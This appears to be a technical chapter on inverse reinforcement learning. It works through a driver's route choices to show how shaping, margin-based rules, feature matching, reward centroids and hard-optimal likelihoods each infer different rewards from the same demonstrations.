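One fitting reward deserves special attention, because it is easy to obtain and useless for most of the purposes that make rewards worth inferring. Set $V=0$ in the formula and keep the true losses. The result is $r(s,a)=-g(s,a)$, which is the optimal advantage function $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. It is also the true reward after shaping with $\Phi=V^*$, since

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')|s,a]-V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s).$$

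As Klassen notes, this choice of potential makes the new optimal value zero in every state, and learning becomes easy. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because the immediate reward for each action already accounts for the action's later consequences.

The advantage function reflects the consequences of actions in the old environment. Its entries are all zero or negative, and the entries for the old policy's actions are all zero. When this function is used as the reward, the old policy earns 0 in any environment with the same states and actions, and no policy can earn more. The old policy therefore remains optimal however the transitions change.

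A driver lives beside a river and works on the other side. The driver can cross by a bridge, take a long detour or use a ferry. The discount factor is 0.9, and the process ends when the driver reaches work.

| Action | Original reward | Advantage | Bridge open | Bridge closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | −1 | 0 | Leads to work | Leads back home |
| Detour | −5 | −4 | Leads to work | Leads to work |
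| Ferry | −8 | −7 | Leads to work | Leads to work |

While the bridge is open, it is the best choice under both rewards. Then the council closes it with a barrier. Driving to the barrier and back also earns −1 under the original reward, and the driver returns home to the same choice. Trying the bridge forever therefore earns $-1/(1-0.9)=-10$, while the detour earns −5, so the driver should take the detour. Under the advantage function, trying the bridge forever earns 0 and the detour earns −4, so the optimal plan is to keep driving up to the barrier.

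The error comes from a single entry, the advantage of 0 for the bridge, which includes the benefit of arriving at work even though the closed bridge no longer provides it. If the shaping term used the true next state, the entry would be $-1+0.9\times(-1)-(-1)=-0.9$. Trying the bridge forever would then earn −9, and the detour, at −4, would correctly be the better plan.

The advantage function still works as a reward if a closure removes the bridge from the list of actions. The driver then chooses between the detour and the ferry, and both rewards favour the detour by 3. The remaining transitions are unchanged, so the shaping terms still cancel. The advantage function fails when an old action remains available but leads somewhere new.

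Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the advantage a "heavily *entangled*" reward, because its value for each action depends on what was optimal in the training environment. In the noise model they use, the advantage is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, for such a model, searching over rewards of this logarithmic form is equivalent to fitting the policy directly, so inferring the advantage function is in effect behavioural cloning.

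### When the old reward meets a new environment

Fu and colleagues tested how much the choice among such rewards matters in practice. In one experiment, an agent had to move a point to a target in a small maze, going round a wall on the left during training and on the right during testing. When the inferred reward could depend on the action, it favoured the old path, which was now blocked. With their method, the agent consistently reached the target only when the reward depended on the state alone.

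They then trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forwards, and disabled and shrank its two front legs for the test. With the state-only reward, the ant learned a new gait, in which it turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, against 315.5 for an ant trained on the true reward and −58.8 for one that used a policy copied from the intact ant. The state-only reward therefore did much better than copying, but did not completely solve the transfer problem.

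The restriction rules out most shaping, since a shaping term usually depends on which action the agent takes and where it leads. Fu and colleagues prove that it recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the demonstrator follows their noise model, and the environment's states are sufficiently connected. The first condition concerns the demonstrator's motives, and the demonstrations may not be enough to check it. The condition fails, for example, for a driver who dislikes the ferry because boats are uncomfortable, since that driver's reward depends on the action.

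If the reward may also depend on the next state, as in the shaping formula, the analyst can infer even less about it from behaviour. In a fixed environment, only the average reward over the possible next states affects behaviour, so a transition that never occurs can have any reward. Trips over an open bridge do not reveal the reward for taking the bridge and ending up at home, which is the one number the analyst needs after the closure.

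Skalse and colleagues generalise this. For any true reward and any two environments with different transition probabilities, there is another reward that gives the same action values in the first environment but arbitrary expected rewards in the second at every state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ. Small differences between a simulator and the real world are enough if they affect many pairs. They point out that the result relies on letting the reward depend on the next state. With rewards $r(s,a)$ this particular freedom disappears, although the bridge example shows that the advantage function still fails.

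The route example has no later states for shaping to exploit, but closing A still causes trouble. If $w_1$ is positive, the next-best route depends on where the weights lie within the wedge that makes A optimal:

| Weight on turns | Best route with A closed | Share of the wedge's directions |
|---|---|---|
| Between $w_1/2$ and $w_1$ | B | 14% |
| Between $-w_1$ and $w_1/2$ | C | 53% |
| Below $-w_1$ | D | 33% |

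Each of the three remaining routes is best under some reward that fits the record perfectly. Assuming that neither weight is negative rules out D but doesn't determine whether B or C is best.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Suppose instead that the analyst only wants an agent that does the demonstrator's job in the same environment. A perfect planner will find the demonstrated policy from any reward that makes that policy uniquely optimal, so the analyst can use any such reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this by comparing the ambiguity in the data with the ambiguity that an application can tolerate. If all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer to the analyst's question, the analyst doesn't need to know which one is true.

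Errors in the inferred reward can matter more when the planner is only approximately optimal. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and the inferred weights are (1, 0.99). Route A is best under both. Under the inferred weights, A has a cost of 9.92 and B has a cost of 9.98, so a planner with a tolerance of 0.1 might return B. Under the true weights, the costs are 2 and 8, a gap 100 times larger. If the inferred reward differed from the true one only by shaping, the gap would be the same under both. This is a reason to care about the whole ranking of policies even when the goal is only to imitate.

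Two inferred rewards may look quite different but differ only by shaping. Jenner and colleagues show that, in a finite environment with given weights on the transitions, each family of rewards related by shaping contains exactly one with the smallest weighted sum of squares. Converting both rewards to this form before comparing them removes any differences due to shaping, but it does not help to identify which family the demonstrator's reward belongs to.

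### Kalman's problem with one state variable

So far the demonstrator has chosen from a finite list of actions. In the problem that Kalman solved in 1964, the state and the control are continuous quantities, and the behaviour can determine more about the cost. The simplest version has one state variable $x$, such as the deviation of a machine from its target position, and one control $u$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=ax+bu,\qquad \text{cost}=\int_0^\infty (qx^2+ru^2)\,dt.$$

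The number $q$ is the penalty on deviation and $r$ is the penalty on effort. An admissible cost has $q\ge 0$ and $r>0$. The analyst knows $a$ and $b$ and sees that the controller always applies $u=-Kx$ with constant gain $K$. The task is to find $q$ and $r$.

For a cost of this form, the lowest achievable total from $x$ is $Px^2$ for some number $P$. Bellman's equation for continuous time requires that

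$$0=\min_u\big[qx^2+ru^2+2Px(ax+bu)\big].$$

The last term is the rate at which the remaining cost changes. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u=-(bP/r)x$, so $K=bP/r$ and $P=rK/b$. Substituting both back into the equation and dividing by $rx^2$ leaves

$$\frac{q}{r}=K^2-\frac{2aK}{b}.$$

This is the scalar Riccati equation, solved for the cost instead of the gain. With $a=b=1$ and $K=3$, the ratio $q/r$ is $9-6=3$. Among costs of the assumed form, only positive multiples of $3x^2+u^2$, such as $300x^2+100u^2$, lead to this controller, so only the scale is unknown. If the analyst also knows $q$, they can calculate $r$, which agrees with Nakano's uniqueness result for a cost with one unknown weight.

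The behaviour determines so much about the cost because the gain can take any value. A slightly higher penalty on deviation produces a slightly higher gain, so observing the gain exactly gives an equation for the cost. Observing a driver choose one of four routes gives only inequalities.

An admissible cost that explains a controller may not exist. Let $K=1.5$, still with $a=b=1$. The system follows $dx/dt=-0.5x$, so the controller brings every deviation back to zero. But the formula gives $q/r=2.25-3=-0.75$, which would reward the controller for deviating, so no admissible cost explains it. Any gain above 1 stabilises this system, but a gain between 1 and 2 is not optimal for any admissible cost. In general, $q\ge 0$ requires $(a-bK)^2\ge a^2$. If deviations would grow at rate $a$ without control, an optimal controller must shrink them at least that fast. This is a scalar instance of Kalman's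 finding that some stable control laws are not optimal for any quadratic cost.

A unique cost is harder to recover when there are more state variables. Consider a cart with position $x$ and velocity $v$, whose control $u$ is its acceleration. The law $u=-x-2v$ is optimal for the cost $x^2+2v^2+u^2$. It is also optimal for $x^2+2v^2+2xv+u^2$, which is not a multiple of the first. The extra term $2xv$ is the rate of change of $x^2$, so its integral has the same value, $-x(0)^2$, for every control that brings the cart to rest at the target. This is potential shaping in continuous time. If the analyst assumes the cost has no product terms, it is again unique up to scale. Control theorists after Kalman worked out general conditions for two costs to yield the same control law under fixed dynamics.

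Even with one state variable, both the uniqueness and the non-existence results depend on the assumed form of the cost. If the cost may include a product of $x$ and $u$, the gain of 1.5, which no cost in the original class could explain, is optimal for $(u+x)^2+0.25x^2$, which is never negative. Substituting $w=u+x$ turns the dynamics into $dx/dt=w$ and the cost into $w^2+0.25x^2$, for which the best choice is $w=-0.5x$, or $u=-1.5x$.

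If the cost can include fourth powers, the gain of 3 no longer identifies a single ratio. The same derivation with a lowest total of $Px^4$ shows that $135x^4+u^4$ also leads to $u=-3x$. Observing the controller under the original dynamics therefore cannot distinguish this cost from $3x^2+u^2$. But if $a$ rises from 1 to 2, so that the machine drifts away from its target twice as fast, the optimal gain becomes about 4.65 under the quadratic cost and about 3.62 under the fourth-power cost.

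## Rules for choosing one reward from the set

To choose one reward from the feasible set, an analyst needs a rule for ranking the rewards in it. Every reward in the set explains the demonstrations perfectly, so the ranking cannot come from the demonstrations and must rest on a preference of the analyst's own. Most published rules select rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives. They measure this advantage differently, and in the route example the rewards they select imply quite different tastes for the same driver.

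### The largest gap to the next-best action

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell choose the reward that most favours the demonstrated action $a_1$ over the next-best action, added up over all states, and subtract a penalty for large rewards:

$$\max_R\ \sum_i\min_{a\ne a_1}\big(P_{a_1}(i)-P_a(i)\big)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\ -\ \lambda\|R\|_1 .$$

Here $P_a(i)$ is row $i$ of the transition matrix, $\|R\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute rewards, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The reward must also satisfy the optimality condition, and no entry may exceed a fixed bound. Doubling a reward doubles its gaps, so without the bound there would be no maximum when the penalty is weak. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the penalty as a preference for simple rewards, since it tends to leave only a few states with a non-zero reward.

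Linear programming can solve this problem, so a solver finds the best answer without getting stuck at a local optimum. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) return to this formulation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* because most later ones lack this property and are harder to reproduce.

As the penalty weight $\lambda$ rises past a threshold, the solution jumps from a reward with an entry at the bound to the zero reward. This happens because the gaps and the penalty both grow in proportion to $R$. Let $G$ be the largest total gap that any fitting reward of size 1 achieves. If $\lambda$ is below $G$, some reward has a positive score, and enlarging it raises the score until an entry reaches the bound. If $\lambda$ is above $G$, every non-zero reward has a negative score, so the zero reward, which scores 0, is best. In the earlier two-state example where the agent always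 stays put, only constant rewards fit, so $G$ is 0 and any positive $\lambda$ gives the zero reward.

For the clean route data, the gap is the smallest of $6w_1-6w_2$, $4w_1-2w_2$ and $6w_1$. If both weights must lie between −1 and 1, the result depends on $\lambda$ as follows:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weights | Gap between A and the next route |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | (1, −1) | 6 |
| Between 2 and 4 | (1, 0) | 4 |
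| Above 4 | (0, 0) | 0 |

Lowering the weight on turns from 0 to −1 adds 2 to the gap and $\lambda$ to the penalty. From the same ten trips, a weak penalty gives a driver who likes a turn as much as they dislike a mile, and a stronger one gives a driver who doesn't care about turns. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) give a version that sums the gaps to all the other actions instead of using only the gap to the next-best one. It produces the same three answers on the routes, but the thresholds move to 8 and 16, so a $\lambda$ that seems moderate in one version may be weak in the other.

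An analyst who has examples of poor behaviour can maximise the gap to those instead, as *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) proposes. In its experiments, a few such examples were enough to avoid a degenerate reward. The examples may still reveal little about the driver's tastes. If the poor example is route D, the gap is $6w_1$, so the best weight on miles is 1, and every weight on turns from −1 to 1 gives the same gap. If it is route B, the gap is $6w_1-6w_2$ and the best weights are (1, −1).

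### Matching feature counts

The performance guarantee of Abbeel and Ng, which does not depend on finding the true reward, rests on feature counts. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the list of expected discounted feature counts under policy $\pi$, so that the policy earns $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If the learner's list is within distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's list $\mu_E$, then for every weight vector of length at most 1,

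$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\ \le\ \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|\ \le\ \varepsilon.$$

The learner therefore performs almost as well as the demonstrator under the true weights, whatever they are. The demonstrator does not have to be optimal, because the learner is compared with what the demonstrator actually achieves.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. The algorithm stops when the margin is $\varepsilon$ or less. For any true weights, some policy on the list is then at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the demonstrator. A designer can inspect the list and pick a policy, or the learner can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the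 average feature counts close to the demonstrator's.

On the clean data, the weights depend on the arbitrary starting policy. If the algorithm starts with route B, the margin is widest in the direction of A's feature counts minus B's, which gives cost weights proportional to (1, −1). Starting with C gives weights proportional to (2, −1), and starting with D gives (1, 0). Route A is the best route under all three, so the algorithm finds the correct policy and stops each time, even though the three sets of weights imply different preferences about turns.

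The noisy data average 2.4 miles and 7.8 turns per trip. A learner who takes A on nine trips in ten and C on the other matches these averages. So does a learner who takes A on 28 trips in 30, B on one and D on one. The two earn the same reward under any weights, yet the second uses two routes that the driver never took. Oh's *Robot Learning* notes that feature matching has too many solutions and needs a further criterion, and Chen and colleagues report that mixtures of extreme policies often imitate poorly in practice.

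The performance guarantee also requires good estimates of the feature counts. Under Abbeel and Ng's bound, about 30,000 demonstrated trajectories are enough for 22 features, a tolerance of 10 percent of the largest possible total reward and a 5 percent chance of failure, though fewer may do. If the true reward includes something outside the feature list, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest reward the features leave out.

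### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, ask for a larger margin over alternatives that are further from the demonstration. They measure the distance with a loss, such as the number of places on the planned path that the teacher did not visit. Let $y_i$ be the $i$th demonstrated route, $c_w(y)$ the cost of route $y$ under weights $w$, and $L_i(y)$ the loss of choosing $y$ when the teacher chose $y_i$. With $n$ demonstrations, the basic problem is

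$$\min_{w,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_i\xi_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad c_w(y)-c_w(y_i)\ \ge\ L_i(y)-\xi_i\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } y.$$

The slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which demonstration $i$ falls short of its required margin, and $\kappa$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this shortfall. Slack is never negative because the demonstrated route has zero loss. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so the problem is a quadratic programme.

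A real map has too many paths to list, so Ratliff and colleagues use the duality between policies and values to replace the path-by-path comparisons with one inequality for each state and action. These are the inequalities of the forward linear programme, with the loss added to the reward. For larger problems, they use an ordinary route planner to find the path with the lowest cost after subtracting each path's loss. The algorithm then raises the weights on features that this path has more of than the teacher's path, lowers the weights on features it has less of, and repeats.

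The smallest weights that meet the margins depend on choices that seem minor. For the clean data, with a loss of 1 for every route except A, the requirements are $6w_1-6w_2\ge1$ for B, $4w_1-2w_2\ge1$ for C and $6w_1\ge1$ for D. The point closest to the origin on the line $4w_1-2w_2=1$ is (0.2, −0.1), which more than satisfies the other two requirements. These weights describe a driver who likes turns, although the same trips are also consistent with a driver who dislikes them. The weight on turns is negative because lowering it helps to separate A from C, which has two fewer turns.

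| Change to the calculation | Weights per mile and per turn | Extra miles accepted for one more turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.5 |
| Measure distance in kilometres | (0.23, −0.04) | 0.19 |
| Reduce the loss for C to 0.5 | (0.17, 0) | 0 |
| Forbid negative weights | (0.25, 0) | 0 |

Changing miles to kilometres makes the rule rely more on distance and less on turns, because a numerically smaller weight per kilometre produces the same margin. The reduced loss for C might be appropriate if C shares half its roads with A. Ratliff and colleagues forbid negative costs for a practical reason: their planner requires positive ones. They also suggest pulling the weights towards a prior guess instead of towards zero, or requiring one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another. Such additions are useful when the analyst has grounds for them, because the analyst can state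 and defend them, unlike a preference that comes from the choice of units.

Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version with separate slack for every state and action, and describes the regularisation as a way to choose one explanation among rewards whose scale is ambiguous. In the routes example, the regularisation also determines whether the inferred reward favours or penalises turns.

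### Slack and the noisy trips

Slack allows the method to produce weights when no informative reward makes every trip optimal. In the noisy data, nine trips require A to be cheaper than C by 1, and the tenth requires the opposite. Let $g$ be the amount by which C costs more than A. Each trip by A has slack of at least $1-g$, and the trip by C has slack of at least $1+g$. For $g$ between 0 and 1, the average slack is therefore at least

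$$0.9(1-g)+0.1(1+g)=1-0.8g.$$

This falls to 0.2 at $g=1$. Beyond that point the trips by A need no slack, while the slack for C continues to grow, so 0.2 is the minimum. The smallest weights with $g=1$ are again (0.2, −0.1), and the other routes add no slack there. Any $\kappa$ of at least 1/16 gives these weights. A smaller $\kappa$ shrinks both weights towards zero in proportion, but the squared penalty never makes them exactly zero.

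With a large enough $\kappa$, the rule returns the same weights, (0.2, −0.1), whether C accounts for none of the ten trips or as many as four. If C accounts for five or more, the rule returns zero.

If every trip is by C, zero weights are the only minimiser, even without the penalty on the size of the weights. They give a slack of exactly 1. C is optimal only under zero weights (proved in the next section), so under any other weights some route is better than C and the slack exceeds 1. The margin rules out the trivial reward only when an informative reward is consistent with the data.

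Ratliff and colleagues trained the method on satellite images of terrain, with one example path for each of two behaviours, following a road and keeping to the trees. The planner reproduced each behaviour on a different part of the map. They also tried a classifier that predicted the next step directly. It was right 70 to 85 percent of the time, but its complete paths were poor. These results are good evidence that the method imitates route choices. The experiments did not test whether it recovers the teacher's reward, and Ratliff and colleagues do not claim that it does. They call the method "agnostic" about whether a real reward exists.

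### Fisher consistency

A learning method is Fisher consistent if its predictions have the lowest possible expected loss when it is given the demonstrator's true policy and features rich enough to represent any policy. Chen and colleagues point out that maximum margin methods are not Fisher consistent, even when the loss is just the number of steps predicted wrongly. They rely on results that Liu and, separately, Tewari and Bartlett published in 2007 about classification, which amounts to a single-step decision problem.

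The routes show how the failure arises. Suppose each route has its own adjustable cost, so that the features impose no restriction, and the driver takes A on 40 percent of trips and B, C and D on 20 percent each. The best single prediction is A, which is wrong 60 percent of the time. If all the costs start equal, lowering A's cost by a small amount $\delta$ reduces the slack by $\delta$ on the 40 percent of trips that use A and increases it by $\delta$ on the other 60 percent, so the average rises by $0.2\delta$. Lowering the cost of any other route raises the average even more. The average slack is therefore smallest at equal costs, where a planner may return B, C or D and be wrong 80 percent of the time. More data would not help, since the calculation already uses the true percentages.

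The problem disappears in this one-step setting if a single route accounts for more than half the trips, as when a driver always takes the same optimal route. It still affects people who vary their choices among many alternatives. On long journeys with many small variations, one exact path may rarely have a majority.

Chen and colleagues propose a different objective that passes the test. The learner chooses a policy to minimise its loss against an opponent that can choose any policy matching the demonstrated feature counts. If the features are rich enough, only the demonstrator's policy matches the counts, so the learner minimises the true loss. Several policies match when the features are only miles and turns, and the learner then minimises its worst-case loss over those policies.

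### The average of the fitting rewards

An analyst can consider the whole feasible set instead of looking for the reward with the widest margin. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) distinguishes three ways to choose a policy for a new environment. Best-case methods pick any reward in the set and plan with it. Worst-case methods pick the policy that minimises the largest possible shortfall over all rewards in the set, and average-case methods pick the one that minimises the average shortfall.

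Suppose A closes and both weights lie between −1 and 1. A best-case method could send the driver by B, C or D. A worst-case method chooses C, whose cost exceeds that of the best open route by at most 2. For B and D, the excess can reach 6. Averaging also favours C. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so minimising the average shortfall is the same as planning with the average reward. If all fitting weights count equally, their average is about (0.56, −0.22), which gives B, C and D costs of 4, 2 and 2.67.

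Without bounds on the weights, the feasible set would be unbounded, the worst shortfall would be infinite and the average would not exist. The bounds also introduce a preference. If all weights between −1 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, A and B are each optimal with probability 37.5 percent and D with probability 25 percent. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a similar bias can occur without features. If every entry of the reward is uniform between −1 and 1, the environment's transitions can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others.

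They remove this bias by bounding values and advantages instead, with the bounds scaled so that every deterministic policy has a feasible set of equal volume. In the formula $r=V-\gamma\mathbb{E}[V']-g$, positive and negative values of $V$ cancel, so the terms in $V$ average to zero. The loss $g$ is zero for the demonstrated action and has the same average for every other action. After rescaling, the average reward, or centroid, is therefore 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the others.

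This reward is easy to estimate because the analyst only has to see each visited state once. If there are 10 such states and the demonstrator reaches each with probability at least 0.1, then 53 sufficiently long trajectories give the exact centroid with 95 percent probability. In the original environment, any policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward.

Planning with the centroid in a new environment is a form of copying. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a grid where the expert moved right for a few steps and stopped. When they reversed the effect of the arrow actions, the resulting policy mostly repeated the expert's actions. The centroid also has the same fault as the advantage function when the bridge in the route example closes. With A closed, B, C and D all have a reward of 0, so the centroid gives no prediction. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that treating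 all policies equally in the old environment does not guarantee equal treatment in the new one.

### Does the choice matter?

People usually defend choosing any reward from the set by saying that the learner only has to perform well where the demonstrations took place. This defence is sound for feature matching if the features cover what the demonstrator cares about, and a margin adds some protection from small planning errors. But a designer who needs only that performance could judge the policy directly, and has little reason to interpret the weights.

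The defence does not cover most of the uses that motivated the rules. Ratliff and colleagues wanted paths across terrain where the teacher had given no example, and Lazzati and Metelli wrote about new environments. For these uses, the analyst needs evidence about the ratio between the weights.

A single trip elsewhere can provide that evidence. Suppose that in another town the driver chooses a route with 3 miles and 2 turns over one with 2 miles and 4 turns. If this choice is also optimal, then $w_1\le 2w_2$. Combined with the trips by A, this puts the weight on turns between $w_1/2$ and $w_1$, so the driver dislikes turns and should take B when A is closed. The worst-case rule and the plain average both gave C. If the analyst adds the new trip to the maximum margin calculation, again with a loss of 1, the weights change from (0.2, −0.1) to about (1.33, 1.17).

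## Why an imperfect demonstration can receive probability zero

The trip in the other town narrows down the weights only if the driver meant to take that route. If the driver had just missed a turning, the analyst would still have concluded that the driver dislikes turns, and nothing in the calculation would have revealed the error. Other mistakes contradict the rest of the data so badly that no informative reward fits all of it. Writing the optimality assumption as a probability model helps show which mistakes do this.

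### The hard-optimal likelihood

Suppose that a demonstrator with reward $R$ takes $H$ steps and produces the trajectory $\tau$. Its probability is

$$P(\tau|R)=\mu_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi_R(a_t|s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),$$

where $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $T$ gives the transition probabilities and $\pi_R(a|s)$ is the probability that this demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$. Considered as a function of $R$, the same expression is the likelihood of the reward. A hard-optimal model sets $\pi_R$ to zero for every non-optimal action. It also needs a rule for ties, and the simplest is to divide the probability equally among the set $A^*_R(s)$ of optimal actions:

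$$\pi_R(a|s)=\begin{cases}1/|A^*_R(s)| & \text{if } a\in A^*_R(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Only the action probabilities depend on $R$, so the other factors don't affect comparisons between rewards. The model multiplies these probabilities, so a single non-optimal action, which has probability zero, makes the whole product zero. A trajectory with 99 optimal actions and one non-optimal action therefore gets the same probability as a trajectory with 100 non-optimal actions.

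The size of the mistake doesn't matter either. Suppose the true weights in the route example are (1, 0.999). Route B then costs 0.006 more than A, equivalent to about ten metres of driving. If the driver takes B once in a lifetime and A on every other trip, the whole history has probability zero under the true weights.

### How soon a careful demonstrator slips

Few demonstrators can meet this standard for long. Suppose someone independently has a 1 percent chance of taking a non-optimal action at each step. Every action in a 100-step trajectory is optimal with probability $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. For fifty such trajectories, or 5,000 steps, the probability falls to $0.99^{5000}\approx 1.5\times10^{-22}$. To have even a 50 percent chance of acting optimally throughout those 5,000 steps, the demonstrator could take a non-optimal action no more than about once in 7,200 steps. At a 1 percent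 error rate, the data will therefore almost certainly have probability zero under the true reward.

Whether an action was a slip depends on the reward, which the analyst is trying to find, so the analyst cannot delete the flawed trajectories and use the remaining 18 or so of the fifty. Even if the analyst could identify the slips, deleting those trajectories would bias the sample, because long journeys offer more chances to slip and would be removed more often.

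### Mistakes that pass for tastes

When the true reward gives the data probability zero, some other informative reward may still fit. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0), so the driver cares only about distance. The driver takes A nine times and then, by mistake, some other route once. For both routes to be optimal, they must have the same cost and no route may be cheaper. The best-fitting weights depend on where the mistake led:

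| Odd trip | Best-fitting weights | Likelihood of the ten trips | Best route with A closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Positive multiples of (1, 1) | 1 in 1,024 | B |
| C | (0, 0) | 1 in 1,048,576 | Any |
| D | Positive multiples of (0, −1) | 1 in 1,024 | D |

If the odd trip is by B, the analyst infers that the driver dislikes a turn exactly as much as a mile. If it is by D, the analyst infers that the driver ignores distance and enjoys turning. Zero weights also fit both datasets, but with a much lower likelihood, because they divide the probability among four routes instead of two. The real driver would take C if A closed, but the analyst would not predict this from either of the first two explanations.

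These errors may be more dangerous than an outright failure, because the analyst gets a reward that fits all the data and sees no sign that anything is wrong. The errors can be small, however. If the true weights were (1, 0.999), the odd trip by B would lead the analyst to infer (1, 1), which is almost right.

### Why route C is never the best choice

An occasional trip by C has no informative explanation. Routes A, B and D average $(2+8+8)/3=6$ miles and $(8+2+8)/3=6$ turns, which are exactly the features of C. Since cost is a weighted sum of features, the cost of C is the average of the costs of A, B and D, whatever the weights.

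Now suppose that C is optimal, so none of the other three routes costs less. Since C's cost is the average of their costs, A, B and D must all cost the same as C. Equal costs for B and D require $8w_1+2w_2=8w_1+8w_2$, which gives $w_2=0$. Equal costs for A and D require $2w_1+8w_2=8w_1+8w_2$, which gives $w_1=0$. Route C is therefore optimal only if $w=(0,0)$.

A single trip by C is enough to eliminate every informative reward, and the proof does not use the nine trips by A. A dataset in which the driver takes C every day also eliminates every informative reward.

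We can see why by plotting each route with its miles on one axis and its turns on the other. A, B and D are the corners of a triangle, and C is inside it. Routes of equal cost lie on a straight line. As this line slides across the triangle towards lower costs, it last touches the triangle at a corner, or along a whole side if it is parallel to that side. It always passes C before then.

The same holds for any number of routes and features. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. A trajectory whose feature counts lie in the interior of the hull can be optimal only under zero weights. Chen and colleagues plot this hull for 15 policies to compare methods. When a single demonstrated trajectory lies on the boundary of the hull, feature matching, maximum margin planning, maximum entropy methods and their own adversarial method all find weights that make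 it optimal. The methods behave very differently when the demonstrations lie inside the hull.

Averages over several trips usually lie inside the triangle too. In the noisy data, the average is inside but close to corner A. A policy with these averages must sometimes take a route that does not have the lowest cost, unless all the routes have the same cost. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) state more generally in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* that "usually no truly optimal policy" achieves the demonstrated feature counts.

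This can happen even when no demonstrator makes a mistake. Suppose three drivers have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and each chooses perfectly, taking routes A, B and D respectively. If an analyst pools their trips and looks for one set of weights, all three routes must be optimal under those weights, which again forces both weights to zero. Monfort (2017), in *Methods in Large Scale Inverse Optimal Control*, raises this objection to maximum margin planning, which assumes that a single cost function explains all the demonstrations. He notes that this assumption does not always hold in complex tasks.

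### What one odd trip does to the posterior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible reward before any data arrive. The analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. With a hard-optimal likelihood, a single trip that is suboptimal under a reward rules that reward out, however strongly earlier trips supported it.

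If the prior gives zero weights a probability of 1 percent and spreads the other 99 percent evenly over all directions of $(w_1,w_2)$, the posterior probability of zero weights falls to about one in ten million after nine trips by A. The informative weights in the wedge, which contains 37.5 percent of the directions, then have a likelihood of 1, while zero weights have a likelihood of $4^{-9}$, or about 1 in 262,000.

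Then the driver takes C. This trip has probability zero under every informative reward and probability 1/4 under zero weights, so the posterior probability of zero weights rises from one in ten million to 1.

No later evidence can undo the change. If the driver took A on the next thousand trips, the analyst would multiply the posterior of each informative reward by 1 a thousand times, and it would remain zero. The driver would then have taken A on 1,009 of 1,010 trips, but the analyst would still expect each of the four routes on a quarter of future trips.

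If the prior excluded zero weights, the analyst cannot reach even this conclusion. The prior multiplied by the likelihood is zero everywhere, so normalising it means dividing zero by zero, and the posterior is undefined. This is worse than being very uncertain, because an uncertain analyst could still learn.

With this prior, an odd trip by B or D has the same effect as one by C, even though some informative weights explain it. Those weights all lie in a single direction, and an evenly spread prior gives any single direction probability zero. To avoid ruling them out, the analyst would have had to give positive prior probability to the driver being exactly indifferent between two routes.

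Maximum likelihood, which selects the reward that makes the data most probable, has a similar problem. For the noisy data with the trip by C, it sets all the weights to zero, with a likelihood of $4^{-10}$. If the analyst rules out that solution, every other choice of weights has a likelihood of zero. A search program then has no gradient to follow and cannot distinguish weights that explain nine of the trips from weights that explain none. Maximum margin planning avoids this because its slack variables give the trip by C a finite penalty.

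The hard-optimal model cannot use the fact that a driver takes A nine times in ten, which an ordinary observer would see as a sign that the driver probably prefers A. If the driver prefers A even slightly, the model predicts that C never occurs. If the driver is indifferent, the tie-breaking rule, not the reward, determines how often each route occurs.

### A reward that fits any consistent behaviour

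The proof for route C depends on the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of miles and turns. If the reward may be any function of the state and the action, an informative reward exists for every deterministic policy $\pi$, including a very bad one. Give the policy's own actions a reward of 1 and all other actions a reward of 0:

$$r(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

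In a process that never ends, following $\pi$ earns 1 at every step, the most any policy can earn. Any other action loses the reward for that step, and the agent cannot make up the loss later, so $\pi$ is the only optimal policy. In a task that ends, an agent might earn more by taking a longer path, so the analyst should instead assign a reward of 0 to $\pi$'s actions and −1 to all others.

With such an indicator reward, the analyst can give probability 1 to any set of action choices in which the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. The analyst can choose an arbitrary action for any state the data do not cover. A long trajectory that never returns to the same state can therefore be given probability 1, even if it contains mistakes.

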